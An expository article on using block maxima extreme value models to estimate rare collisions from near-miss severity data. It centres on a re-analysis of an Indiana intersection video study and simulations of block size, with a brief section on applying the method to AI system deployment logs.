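# Block maxima models for estimating rare collisions and other severe events from AI system logs: block size and the stationarity assumption

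## How the worst near miss in each block yields a collision estimate

The block maxima method estimates how often something happens when it is too rare to count. An analyst cuts a record into blocks of equal size (an hour, a day, a thousand events), keeps only the largest value in each block, and fits a three-parameter curve to those values. The curve extends past the data, so the analyst can use it to estimate the chance of a value larger than any yet observed. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, call this the oldest and best-established approach to sample extremes, and credit Emil Gumbel with promoting it among engineers in the 1950s. It is classically used to study floods and storms.

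Traffic safety researchers have applied extreme value theory to near misses. Ali, Haque and Mannering (2023) review more than two decades of this work in *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory*. They expect demand for it to grow with automated vehicles, because developers will probably have to judge software changes from near misses before enough crashes accumulate. Operators of other AI systems are in a similar position, with large logs of ordinary use that contain many small failures and few or no severe ones.

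### Why counting collisions fails

Suppose collisions happen at random at an intersection, at an average rate of one a year. The chance of seeing no collisions is about 37% in a given year and 5% over three years. An engineer who counts three collisions in three years can conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is between 0.2 and 2.9, a range that includes both fairly safe intersections and ones that need rebuilding.

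In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, a Purdue University study for the Indiana Department of Transportation, Songchitruksa and Tarko give three years as the usual minimum period for a crash count and list other problems with relying on such counts. People do not report every crash, and the share they report varies with location and injury severity. A new road has no crash history. Police reports are often vague about what happened before the impact, so even a good count gives little information about causes. Counting also reveals that a junction is dangerous only after people have crashed there.

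Near misses are far more common than crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko picture traffic events as a pyramid, with undisturbed passages at the base, conflicts of growing severity above them, and crashes at the tip. Using the lower layers to estimate crashes requires assuming that the same process produces both near misses and crashes, which no amount of near-miss data can check. If most near misses at a junction come from impatient drivers who take risks knowingly, and most crashes come from drivers who never saw the other car, the near misses are poor evidence of how often crashes will happen.

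Researchers had tried to use near misses since the 1960s, mostly by counting them at many sites and regressing crash counts on the totals. This approach assumes that the risk per near miss is the same at every site, and it needs crash counts for calibration. Songchitruksa and Tarko describe the findings as mixed at best. The block maxima method needs neither this assumption nor crash counts because it uses the severity of each near miss, not just the number of them. An analyst can apply it to a single intersection with no recorded crash. It replaces the crash data with an extrapolation, which assumes that severity varies smoothly from the observed near misses to the collision.

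### Two ways to score a near miss

The method requires a severity score, a continuous measure of how close an event came to the harm of interest. Traffic researchers mostly use one of two time-based measures.

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. For one car closing on another, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary queue 30 metres ahead has a TTC of 2 seconds. TTC changes as drivers brake or swerve, and analysts usually keep the smallest value in the encounter, which requires tracking both vehicles continuously.

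Post-encroachment time (PET) is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it. If a turning car clears a spot and a crossing car reaches it 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Measuring it takes only two clock readings and no guesses about what the drivers would have done. But a driver who brakes hard and stops short produces a long PET, even though the encounter was frightening. Songchitruksa and Tarko also cite Chin and Quek's objection that a short PET may reflect a driver's willingness to accept a small gap rather than a narrow escape.

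Extreme value theory is usually written for large values, but TTC and PET shrink towards zero as danger grows, so analysts negate them. A TTC of 1.3 seconds becomes −1.3, a TTC of 0.6 seconds becomes −0.6, and the second is now the larger number. The worst near miss in an hour is then the hour's block maximum, and a collision is any value of zero or more. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this convention for TTC, as Songchitruksa and Tarko do for PET. Measured values of negated TTC are never positive, but the fitted curve extends past zero, and the analyst counts everything beyond that point as a collision.

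### The extreme value theorem

Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent observations that all have the same distribution function $F$, where $F(z)$ is the probability that a single observation is at most $z$. The largest is at most $z$ only if every one of them is, so

$$\Pr(M_n \le z) = F(z)^n .$$

In practice, an analyst doesn't know $F$ and has to estimate it, and raising that estimate to the power $n$ magnifies small errors. With a thousand observations per block, an estimate of 0.9990 for $F(z)$ gives a 37% chance that the block maximum stays below $z$, while an estimate of 0.9995 gives 61%.

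The extreme value theorem, which Fisher and Tippett published in 1928 and Gnedenko completed in 1943, offers a way round. Suppose that some choice of constants $a_n > 0$ and $b_n$ makes the distribution of $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ settle down as $n$ grows, to a limit that is not concentrated on a single point. Then that limit has to be a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

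for all $z$ at which the inner bracket is positive. When $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $\exp\{-\exp(-(z-\mu)/\sigma)\}$. The theorem plays the part for maxima that the central limit theorem plays for averages, with a weaker guarantee: it restricts what the limit can be, and leaves open whether there is one.

The location $\mu$ marks where the block maxima centre, and the scale $\sigma$ how widely they spread. The shape $\xi$ fixes how fast the upper tail dies out, and its sign separates three types:

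- With $\xi < 0$ (the Weibull type) the tail stops dead at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, and larger values are impossible.
- With $\xi = 0$ (the Gumbel type) the tail has no end but falls off exponentially.
- With $\xi > 0$ (the Fréchet type) it falls off only as a power of $z$, so very large values remain a live possibility.

Which type applies depends on the tail of $F$. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, list the standard cases: maxima of uniformly distributed observations have shape −1, those of normal and exponential observations have shape 0, and those of Cauchy observations, which are heavy-tailed, have shape +1. An analyst can estimate the shape from the block maxima without knowing $F$, usually by maximum likelihood, which selects the $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ that make the observed maxima most probable. The textbook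 error bars for these estimates hold only when $\xi$ is above −0.5.

### From the fitted curve to a yearly rate

With negated times, the probability that a block contains a collision is the area of the fitted curve at or beyond zero:

$$R = 1 - G(0) = 1 - \exp\left\{-\left(1 - \frac{\xi\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

If $\xi$ is negative and the tail stops at or below zero, $R$ is zero. Songchitruksa and Tarko treat $R$ as the expected number of collisions in the block, which is accurate as long as $R$ is small. The yearly figure is $R$ times the number of blocks in a year, or the sum of the $R$ values if conditions differ from block to block. Indiana averages 12.09 hours of daytime a day, which makes about 4,413 hourly blocks or 17,651 fifteen-minute blocks a year. The multiplication is valid only for hours like the ones observed, so recordings from weekday afternoons can't be used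 to estimate collisions on Saturday night.

The same curve yields a second quantity, the return level. This is the severity that block maxima exceed on average once in a stated number of blocks. For once in $1/p$ blocks it is

$$z_p = \mu - \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(1 - \{-\log(1-p)\}^{-\xi}\right),$$

or $\mu - \sigma\log\{-\log(1-p)\}$ when $\xi = 0$. A one-year return level of −0.4 seconds means that the closest call in a typical year misses by about 0.4 seconds. A return level above zero means that the analyst should expect a collision within the year. Songchitruksa and Tarko find return levels useful for ranking quiet sites, where every estimate of $R$ is close to zero and comparisons between them carry little meaning. A return level does not convert into a crash frequency, though, and that is the figure road agencies want.

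### Why the shape parameter decides the answer

Suppose the hourly maxima of negated TTC at an intersection have location −2.0 seconds and scale 0.4 seconds. Zero is five scale units above the location, because $2.0/0.4 = 5$. The collision probability for an hour is therefore $1 - \exp\{-(1 + 5\xi)^{-1/\xi}\}$, which depends only on the shape parameter $\xi$.

| Shape | Where the tail ends | Chance of a collision in an hour | Collisions per year (4,413 hours) | One-year return level |
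|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 s | nil | 0 | −0.37 s |
| −0.1 | +2.0 s | about 1 in 1,000 | 4 | +0.27 s |
| 0 | no end | about 1 in 150 | 30 | +1.36 s |
| +0.1 | no end | about 1 in 58 | 76 | +3.26 s |

With the same location and scale, changing the shape from −0.2 to +0.1 raises the intersection's estimated collision rate from zero to more than one a week. The estimate is zero at −0.2 because the tail ends exactly at zero.

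Ordinary hours do little to distinguish the four cases, since the median hourly worst TTC is 1.85 or 1.86 seconds in all of them. Even the worst tenth of hours are not very different, with TTCs below about 1.27 seconds at shape −0.2 and below about 0.99 seconds at shape +0.1. An analyst with a few dozen hourly maxima has to infer the shape from three or four of the largest, and an error of 0.1 in either direction changes the yearly rate by a large factor. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025), which fits GEV distributions to PET values, notes that the shape parameter can be hard to estimate accurately. A point estimate of a collision rate is therefore close to worthless without an interval, which should above all reflect the uncertainty in $\xi$.

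### What happens when blocks are merged

The choice of an hour was arbitrary. Suppose the analyst merges every $m$ hours into one longer block. If the hourly maxima are independent and follow $G$, the maximum of the merged block has distribution

$$G(z)^m = \exp\left\{-m\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

The factor $m$ equals $(m^{-\xi})^{-1/\xi}$, so it can move inside the bracket, which turns into $m^{-\xi}\left(1 + \xi(z-\mu)/\sigma\right)$. This is still a straight line in $z$, so the result is again a GEV distribution. Matching the slope of the line gives the new scale, and finding the $z$ at which the line equals 1 gives the new location:

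$$\mu_m = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{m^{\xi}-1}{\xi}, \qquad \sigma_m = \sigma\, m^{\xi}, \qquad \xi_m = \xi .$$

For $\xi = 0$ the location rises by $\sigma\log m$ and the scale stays put. Statisticians call this property max-stability.

In the invented example with shape −0.1, merging twelve hours into one block moves the location from −2.0 to −1.12 seconds and shrinks the scale from 0.4 to 0.31. The chance of a collision in a block rises to 1 in 86, but there are a twelfth as many blocks, so the yearly rate is still 4.3. The yearly rate stays exactly the same if the analyst adds up $-\log G(0)$ over the blocks. Adding up $R$ instead counts a block with two collisions only once, which matters when collisions are common. At shape +0.1, merging lowers the yearly sum of $R$ from 76 to 69, while the sum of $-\log G(0)$ stays at 76.5.

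If the model held exactly, block size would make no difference to the yearly rate. The analyst can therefore test the model without observing any collisions, by fitting it to short blocks, computing what the formula implies for long blocks, and comparing the result with a direct fit to the long blocks. If the two differ by more than sampling error, some part of the model is wrong.

Belzile and Davison turned this comparison into a formal likelihood ratio test and applied it to weather and river records. For the Thames at Kingston, the fit to 142 annual maxima implied a location of 341.5, a scale of 92.4 and a shape of −0.06 for two-year maxima, while the direct fit to two-year maxima gave 338.3, 96.6 and −0.06. None of their tests found a departure, so one-year blocks seem long enough for that river. For daily maximum wind gusts at Cheeseboro, California, the tests rejected one-day blocks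 outright, found strong evidence against two-day blocks, and accepted four-day blocks. The one-day fit put the fifty-year maximum far above 92 miles per hour, the highest gust in the record, whereas the four-day fit put its median at about 87, with a 95% interval from 83 to 105.

A looser version of the check compares only the shape parameter. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) refitted annual temperature extremes with blocks of two, five and ten years. For warm extremes, the differences in shape scattered around zero. According to the study, such agreement may not be enough to justify predictions of events expected less than once in the length of the record. Collision estimates usually involve such events, and two block sizes can agree over the range of the data but share the same error beyond it.

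### Three assumptions that people run together

Textbook derivations assume that observations are independent, that they are identically distributed, and that the block size grows without limit. The consequences differ depending on which assumption fails.

Observations are identically distributed if the same probabilities apply to each one. This assumption fails when traffic doubles at five o'clock or the city retimes the signals in March. Observations are independent if knowing one does not help predict the next. Near misses are not independent when they come in bunches, as when a signal releases a tight group of cars and one abrupt manoeuvre sets off several more. A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. A stationary series can still be dependent, because near misses can be bunched within each hour even if every hour resembles the others. Observations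 can also be independent while their distribution gets steadily worse.

Changing conditions and dependence between events look alike on a graph. Songchitruksa and Tarko noticed that short PETs at their sites tended to follow other short PETs, and they suggested that either conditions varied over the day or each event depended on the ones before it.

Dependence between observations does comparatively little harm, because the theorem extends to stationary series whose extremes are nearly independent when far apart in time. The block maxima still follow a GEV distribution with the same shape parameter, but its location and scale shift by an amount that depends on the extremal index, which measures how strongly extremes cluster. The analyst estimates both parameters from the maxima, so the estimates already include the shift. Bücher and Zhou add that the worst moments of neighbouring blocks usually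 lie well apart, so an analyst can treat the maxima as roughly independent even when the raw observations are not. This reasoning fails if a bad spell lasts longer than a block.

A changing distribution is a more serious problem. If half the hours at the invented intersection with shape 0 are busy, with location −1.6, and half are quiet, with location −2.4, the average location is still −2.0, for which the formula gives a collision about once in 150 hours. The true average is once in 97 hours, because the busy hours add more risk than the quiet ones remove. If a single GEV were fitted to all the hours, a wider scale and a different shape would account for part of the difference, but there is no general rule for how far off the extrapolation would be. The usual remedy is a non-stationary model, in which the parameters vary with time or with measured conditions such as traffic volume.

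The choice of block size can also reduce non-stationarity, but it can't remove a trend that runs through the entire record. A day-long block contains a full daily cycle, so daily maxima may be identically distributed when hourly maxima are not. Belzile and Davison used daily wind maxima because the hourly maxima were clearly non-stationary.

The remaining assumption is that blocks are long enough for the limiting distribution to be a good approximation, which can fail even when the observations are independent and identically distributed. The number of observations in a block matters more than its duration. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* uses one signal cycle as the block, which suits engineers who want real-time warnings, but a single cycle may contain only a few encounters between cars and pedestrians. Using longer blocks reduces the risk of bias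 but leaves fewer maxima to fit.

### Modelling every large value instead

The main alternative, peaks over threshold, does away with blocks. The analyst picks a high threshold $u$ and models every value above it. A companion theorem gives the distribution of the excess $y$ over a high threshold as approximately

$$H(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad \sigma_u = \sigma + \xi(u-\mu),$$

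which is the generalised Pareto distribution. The shape $\xi$ is the same as in the GEV. In the invented example with shape −0.1, set the threshold at a TTC of 1.5 seconds. About 26 events per hundred hours fall below it, and one in 269 of those reaches zero. Multiplying the two gives one collision in about 1,000 hours, as before.

Threshold models use every event beyond a chosen severity, whereas a block maxima analysis discards the second-worst event in a terrible hour and keeps the worst event of an uneventful one. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a study of signals that give pedestrians a head start, used thresholds to avoid discarding useful data. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites earlier traffic research in which thresholds worked better than blocks. However, the threshold has to be chosen, and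 Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, warns that arbitrary choices can bias the result and proposes estimating the threshold along with the rest of the model. Events beyond the threshold can also cluster, and those in the same cluster are dependent. The analyst must either model the dependence, as the pedestrian study did, or use an arbitrary rule to reduce each cluster to its worst event. Songchitruksa and Tarko chose blocks mainly to avoid this problem.

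Bücher and Zhou compared the block and threshold methods mathematically and found that neither is better in general. Which one converges faster depends on the distribution that generated the data. For dependent series, they recommend thresholds for the probability that a single observation is extreme, and blocks for return levels, because blocks then require no separate estimate of clustering. Estimating how often an hour will contain a collision is a return-level problem.

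### What a deployment log contains

A deployment log records what an AI system did in real use. For an automated vehicle, it contains the positions and speeds of the car and of everything its sensors detected, recorded many times a second, from which TTC and PET can be calculated. For a language model, it contains conversations, along with the time, the model version, an account identifier, any actions the model took through other software, and sometimes a user complaint or the output of an automatic filter. Analysts can use the times and event counts to try different block sizes, the version numbers to find when the data probably stopped being identically distributed, and the account identifiers to check whether fifty alarming events came from fifty people or from one.

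A conversation has no direct measure of severity comparable to a time on a stopwatch, so the analyst has to construct a score, and it needs to be fine-grained. If reviewers rate incidents from 1 to 5, and fives occur at all, the maximum of a long enough block is almost certain to be 5. The maxima then have no spread for a GEV distribution to describe, so the analyst can't use them to extrapolate to worse events.

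## Right-angle collisions at twelve Indiana intersections

The most direct test of the method is to estimate collisions at places where the police have already counted them. Songchitruksa and Tarko did this at signalised intersections in Indiana, in the study that founded this line of traffic research. They considered only right-angle collisions, in which two cars going straight on crossing roads hit each other. Between April and July 2003 they filmed 18 intersections for about eight hours each, on one weekday per site. They took counts of daytime right-angle collisions at the same intersections from police reports for 1997 to 2000. They did not use these counts to fit the model, so the counts could serve as a check, provided that nothing important had changed at the sites in between.

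### From eight hours of video to 32 maxima

The severity score was post-encroachment time (PET), where zero means a collision. The team first tried using software to measure the gaps between vehicles. Checking the software's candidates against the video recovered 79% of the short gaps, but only 9% of the candidates checked were real. The team didn't want to lose events that were already rare, so students stepped through the footage at 30 frames per second, which took one to three hours for each hour of video. They ignored PETs above eight seconds as too far from a crash to be informative.

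Eight hours contain 32 blocks of 15 minutes. Songchitruksa and Tarko gave several reasons for this block length. Longer blocks would have left too few maxima for the fitting algorithm to find a solution easily. Traffic engineers already count vehicles in 15-minute intervals. And 30 observations are, by a common rule of thumb, enough for many limit theorems to apply.

The rule of thumb is about the number of maxima, but the extreme value theorem requires many events in each block. Site 97901, where State Road 26 meets 18th Street, had 573 recorded PETs, or about 18 per block. Site 87905 had 68, or about two per block. The team's simulations later suggested a minimum of ten per block, which only three of the twelve sites in the final analysis reached. Some quarter-hour blocks had no PET under eight seconds and therefore no maximum, and the team set their collision risk to zero. This left Site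 87905 with 15 maxima instead of 32.

The team excluded six of the 18 sites. Two had incomplete recordings, and four had fewer than 30 PETs of six seconds or less, which made the fits unstable. The team did not regard the loss of these four as serious, reasoning that intersections with few short PETs are less likely to have many collisions. But one of the four, site 97940, had seven daytime crashes in four years, and only one of the 18 sites had more. It also had the fewest recorded PETs of the 16 sites with complete data. Excluding it removed the hardest kind of case for the method, an intersection with many crashes and few near misses.

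### Taking several values from each block

Thirty-two maxima are few for estimating three parameters, so the team also used the second and sometimes the third most severe PET in each block. The r-largest method makes this possible. Write $\tau(z) = (1 + \xi(z-\mu)/\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$, so that the GEV distribution is $\exp\{-\tau(z)\}$. For the $r$ largest values in a block, $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_r$, the joint density is approximately

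$$f(z_1,\dots,z_r) = \exp\{-\tau(z_r)\}\,\prod_{k=1}^{r}\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\tau(z_k)^{1+\xi}.$$

The product gives the density of events at the observed values, and the exponential is the probability that the block contains no other event above $z_r$. The parameters $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ are those of the ordinary GEV distribution, and with $r = 1$ the formula reduces to the GEV density. An analyst can therefore estimate the parameters from several values per block and then calculate the collision probability from the distribution of the maximum, as before.

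A larger $r$ gives more data and smaller standard errors, but the lower-ranked values are less extreme, and the limiting formula may not describe them well. In the team's diagnostic plots, the second and third values lay further from the fitted curve than the maxima did. The team used $r = 1$ for sites with up to 90 PETs of six seconds or less, $r = 2$ for sites with up to 300, and $r = 3$ above that. This rule gave 96 values for site 97901.

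Using several values from each block has another drawback. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, Songchitruksa's doctoral dissertation on the same project, recommends blocks as an elegant way to deal with dependence between events, but this advantage applies only when each block supplies a single maximum. The joint formula for several values assumes independent observations, so if the three worst PETs in a quarter-hour all come from one bad minute, they are counted as three separate pieces of evidence about the tail.

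### A location that follows the traffic

The first models used the same parameters for every quarter-hour of the day. The estimated shape parameter was negative at all 16 sites. The estimated number of crashes in four years was zero at 12 sites, below two at three others, and 842 at site 97903.

Plots of the data suggested one reason for the poor results. PETs tended to get shorter in the afternoon as traffic increased, so the maxima were not identically distributed. The team responded with a non-stationary model in which the location for quarter-hour $t$ is

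$$\mu_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_t + \beta_2 V_t .$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of PETs below 4.5 seconds in that quarter-hour, and $V_t$ measures conflicting traffic. $V_t$ is the square root of the product of the through traffic on the two roads, so it is zero if either road is empty. The analyst still fits the model by maximum likelihood, but now estimates the $\beta$ coefficients, which give each block its own $\mu_t$. The scale and shape can also vary, usually with a formula for $\log\sigma$ to keep the scale positive. The team tried this too, but varying the location improved the fit most, so they kept the scale and shape constant. Later Bayesian models extend the same idea.

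At site 97901, the fitted location parameter was −4.77 seconds for a quarter-hour with no PET below 4.5 seconds, and it rose by 0.30 seconds for each PET below that threshold. With the fitted scale and shape, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 6,500 in a quarter-hour with no such PETs and about 1 in 320 in a quarter-hour with six. The four-year estimate is the average chance over the filmed quarter-hours, multiplied by the number of daytime quarter-hours in four years.

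To decide whether a site needed each extra term, the team used a deviance test. If $\ell_0$ is the maximised log-likelihood of the simpler model and $\ell_1$ that of the larger model that contains it, the deviance is

$$D = 2(\ell_1 - \ell_0).$$

If the extra term has no effect, $D$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which for one extra parameter exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. At site 87906, adding the count of short PETs gave a deviance of 28.2, and then adding traffic volume gave a further 4.5, so the team kept both. At site 87909 the figures were 35.1 and 0.5, so they kept only the count. They used the count alone at eight sites and both terms at four. At two of those four, the algorithm had failed to fit the model with the count alone, so the team could not test whether traffic volume improved on it.

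The count is a questionable choice because it comes from the same PETs as the maxima. A quarter-hour's maximum is above −4.5 seconds exactly when its count is above zero. The two would be correlated, and the deviance large, even at an intersection where conditions stayed the same all day, so a large deviance for the count is weak evidence that conditions were changing. Traffic volume does not have this problem because the team counted vehicles separately. Volume alone significantly improved the fit at six of the ten sites where the comparison worked.

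### How the estimates compared with the crash records

The table gives the results for the selected models. The number of fitted values can exceed 32 because of the r-largest method.

| Site | Values fitted | Shape | Crashes, 1997–2000 | Four-year estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87905 | 15 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 291 |
| 87906 | 58 | −0.27 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| 87907 | 30 | −0.83 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
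| 87909 | 64 | −0.05 | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| 87915 | 61 | −0.17 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 87930 | 25 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 112 |
| 87933 | 62 | −0.23 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
| 97901 | 96 | +0.03 | 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 |
| 97903 | 96 | −0.11 | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 97905 | 60 | −0.45 | 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 97911 | 26 | −0.46 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 253 |
| 97920 | 31 | −0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

The observed crash count falls inside the 95% interval at nine of the twelve sites, but most of the intervals are wide enough to include almost any plausible count. The narrowest of those nine runs from 0 to 44 crashes, and using that range for every site, without filming anything, would have included all twelve counts. The other three intervals are the only narrow ones, with upper limits close to zero at sites that had one, three and seven crashes.

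The intervals are wide mostly because the shape parameter is uncertain. To build each interval, Songchitruksa and Tarko drew 25,000 sets of parameters from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with a spread that matched their standard errors, and calculated the crash frequency for each set. At site 97901 the shape was 0.032, with a standard error of 0.109. If every quarter-hour there had two post-encroachment times below 4.5 seconds, the fitted shape would imply about 29 crashes in four years. With the other parameters unchanged, lowering the shape by one standard error would reduce that to 0.02 crashes, and raising it by one would increase it to about 220. They attribute the wide intervals to the short observation period, and their simulations suggested that about 50 days of filming would match the precision of four years of crash records.

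The narrow intervals are not necessarily more reliable. Drawing parameters from a normal distribution is justified only when the shape parameter is above −0.5, a condition the team cites. The shape parameter at site 87907 was −0.83, so its interval of 0 to 0 has no sound basis, and the site had three crashes.

*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko's 2006 journal paper on this work, gives a different figure, seven sites out of twelve. This is the number of sites where the model's single best estimate fell inside an interval built from the crash count. The interval allows for chance variation in crash counts, so a site with seven crashes in four years could have a true four-year average anywhere from 2.8 to 14.4. This is the stricter test because it ignores the model's uncertainty.

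The count of seven may be too high. Recalculating the intervals from the estimates in the table puts only five of the twelve inside. The total reaches seven if two estimates of zero are also counted, at sites that had one crash each and whose intervals begin at 0.025. An estimate of exactly zero should not count at any site that has had a crash, because a crash can't happen where there is no risk. Six of the twelve estimates were zero to three decimal places, and those six sites had 16 crashes in total.

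### Site 97903: short gaps that were not close calls

At site 97903, where US-52 meets McCarty Lane, the model estimated 387 crashes in four years (nearly two a week), but the police had recorded seven.

The video showed that this happened because queues backed up into the intersection during busy periods. A car would creep out of the crossing area, and a car from the other road would enter almost immediately. This produces a very short PET even though both drivers are moving slowly and can see each other. The site had 59 PETs of three seconds or less in eight hours, while none of the other 15 sites with complete data had more than nine. Of the 59, 17 were one second or less, and the shortest was 0.1 seconds.

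The team had anticipated the problem and tried to filter out some of these events using encroachment time, which is how long the first vehicle occupies the shared spot. A long encroachment time indicates a slow vehicle, so at site 97903 they removed the fifth of PETs with the longest encroachment times. They did not remove every queue event because that would have meant assuming that a congested intersection is safe. Filtering and the non-stationary model together reduced the estimate from 842 to 387, still 55 times the recorded number.

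The extrapolation assumes that short PETs and collisions lie on the same continuum, but the PETs here came from at least two. A one-second PET after a driver runs a red light is much more dangerous than a one-second PET in a crawling queue, but the model treats them as equally severe. Letting the location vary with the count of short PETs made this worse in one respect, because each additional queue event increased the estimated danger. Songchitruksa and Tarko suggest modelling the two kinds of event separately. More footage of the same queues would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting it.

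The interval of 4 to 1,981 contains the seven observed crashes, so this site counts as one of the nine successes, although the 90% interval starts at 15 and therefore excludes seven.

### Site 97905: a tail that ended before the collision

Site 97905, where State Road 26 meets Earl Avenue, also had seven crashes, but the model estimated none. The shortest PET in the eight hours was 2.9 seconds, and the fitted shape was −0.45, so the fitted distribution ends not far beyond the data. The four-year return level was −1.77 seconds, which means that, under the model, the vehicles in the closest encounter in four years of daytime traffic would typically miss each other by almost two seconds.

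The estimate of zero collisions is less certain than it looks. The fitted distribution's upper limit was 1.76 seconds above its location parameter, which started at −5.34 seconds and rose by 0.92 seconds for each PET below 4.5 seconds. The model therefore gave a quarter-hour no chance of a collision unless it had at least four such PETs, and none of the filmed quarter-hours did. With the same coefficients, a single quarter-hour with four would have raised the four-year estimate from zero to about five. The simulated interval of 0 to 0 leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes that the 32 filmed quarter-hours represent the four years perfectly.

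The sample was imperfect because it rained from four to six o'clock on the day of filming. PETs grew longer in the evening rush hour even though traffic increased, and Songchitruksa and Tarko suspect that drivers were compensating for the wet road. That hour supplied one-eighth of the record, and the model had no term for weather. The fitting was also questionable, because adding traffic volume to the stationary model lowered the likelihood. That can't happen if both fits use the same data and reach their true maximum. The team thought the algorithm had probably stopped at a local optimum.

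The mismatch in conditions affected the whole validation, because the team filmed on spring and summer weekdays, mostly in good weather, but compared the results with daytime crashes from the entire year. Only 23 of the 58 crashes at the twelve sites had occurred outside winter, on a weekday and in normal weather. At site 97911, all four daytime crashes were in winter and the filming took place in May, so an estimate of zero there might have been right for May. A model that varies with traffic volume can't estimate the risk from icy roads if it was fitted without data from them.

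### What the 0.93 correlation leaves out

Songchitruksa and Tarko found a correlation of 0.93 between estimated and recorded crashes, which they considered very promising. That figure excludes site 97903. The correlation across all twelve sites in the table is 0.22.

The correlation across the remaining eleven sites also depends heavily on site 97901, which had by far the most crashes and by far the highest estimate. A single point that far from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Without it, the correlation among the other ten is 0.64. Estimates can also correlate highly with recorded crashes and still be too high or too low. The estimate for site 97901 was twice the recorded number, and the typical error across the eleven sites (the root mean square) was 6.0 crashes. Giving every site the eleven-site average of 4.6 crashes would have produced a typical error of only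 4.8, although calculating that average requires crash data, which the model doesn't use.

The four-year return level did better when the team included every site, with a correlation of 0.63. It is less sensitive to a bad fit, since sites 97901 and 97903 had almost the same return level although their estimated crash counts differed by a factor of eleven. But it gives only a ranking, and a much simpler measure ranked the twelve intersections better than either quantity from the fitted tail. The number of PETs of 6.5 seconds or less in the same eight hours has a correlation of 0.78 with recorded crashes across all twelve sites, and 0.84 without site 97903. This count can't be converted to a collision rate without crash data.

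## Simulated data with a known tail: what block size does to the estimate

The Indiana crash records could show that an estimate was wrong, but not whether the error came from the short filming period, the quarter-hour blocks, the rain or the severity score. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the distribution that generates the near misses and therefore knows the true collision rate. Songchitruksa and Tarko built such a simulation for two of their intersections, site 97901 (18 crashes in four years) and site 87906 (six).

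### Crash estimates from simulated days

At each site they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the PETs under six seconds, constraining the fit to agree closely with the police count. Under the fitted curves, about one in 38,000 of these PETs is a collision at site 97901 and one in 36,000 at site 87906. Site 97901 has more crashes because it has about three times as many short PETs.

The team then generated artificial eight-hour days. They drew the number of PETs in each block from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate, and the length of each PET from the fitted curve. They fitted a GEV distribution to the block maxima as if they didn't know the crash rate. They repeated this with different block lengths and with between one and 500 days of data.

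| Site | Block length | PETs of eight seconds or less per block | Crash estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87906 | 15 minutes | 6 | too low |
| 87906 | 30 minutes | 12 | no visible bias |
| 87906 | 1 hour | 24 | no visible bias, wide scatter |
| 97901 | 15 minutes | 18 | no visible bias |
| 97901 | 1 hour | 72 | no visible bias, wide scatter |

The team based its minimum of ten PETs per block on these results. For records of five days or less, they still preferred quarter-hour blocks, so that the fit would have enough maxima.

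The rule of ten is less general than it looks, because the simulated near misses suited the method unusually well. Suppose the number of events beyond a threshold $u$ in a block is Poisson with mean $\lambda$, and the excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that no event exceeds a higher level $z$ is then

$$\Pr(M \le z) = \exp\left\{-\lambda\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{z-u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

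This is already a GEV distribution, at any block length. Above the threshold, the simulated maxima had no limit left to approach.

The bias probably came from blocks with no PET under six seconds. The published crash probabilities imply about three such PETs per quarter-hour at site 87906, so about 5% of its quarter-hours had none. That share drops to 0.3% for half-hours, and at site 97901 it is below one in 10,000 even for quarter-hours. The team filled these empty blocks with longer PETs drawn from a uniform distribution, then fitted a single GEV curve to the uneventful and dangerous blocks together, so the uneventful ones could distort the tail.

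Belzile and Davison had a similar problem with rainfall at Abisko in Swedish Lapland, where dry weeks produced maxima near zero and greatly raised the estimated shape parameter. They left-censored every maximum below 10 millimetres, so that only the fact that it was below 10, not its exact value, entered the likelihood. This applied to 62% of the weekly maxima and 19% of the monthly ones. An analyst with many uneventful blocks can do the same without lengthening the blocks.

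The team also based its advice to film for about 50 days on this simulation. Their benchmark was the uncertainty in a four-year crash count. By the usual Poisson calculation, 18 crashes are compatible with a true four-year average between 10.7 and 28.4, and six crashes are compatible with an average between 2.2 and 13.1. The simulated estimates converged quickly between five and 50 days, and slowly after that. For site 87906, 30 days seemed enough. At either site, 15 days were enough to establish that the four-year return level was above zero.

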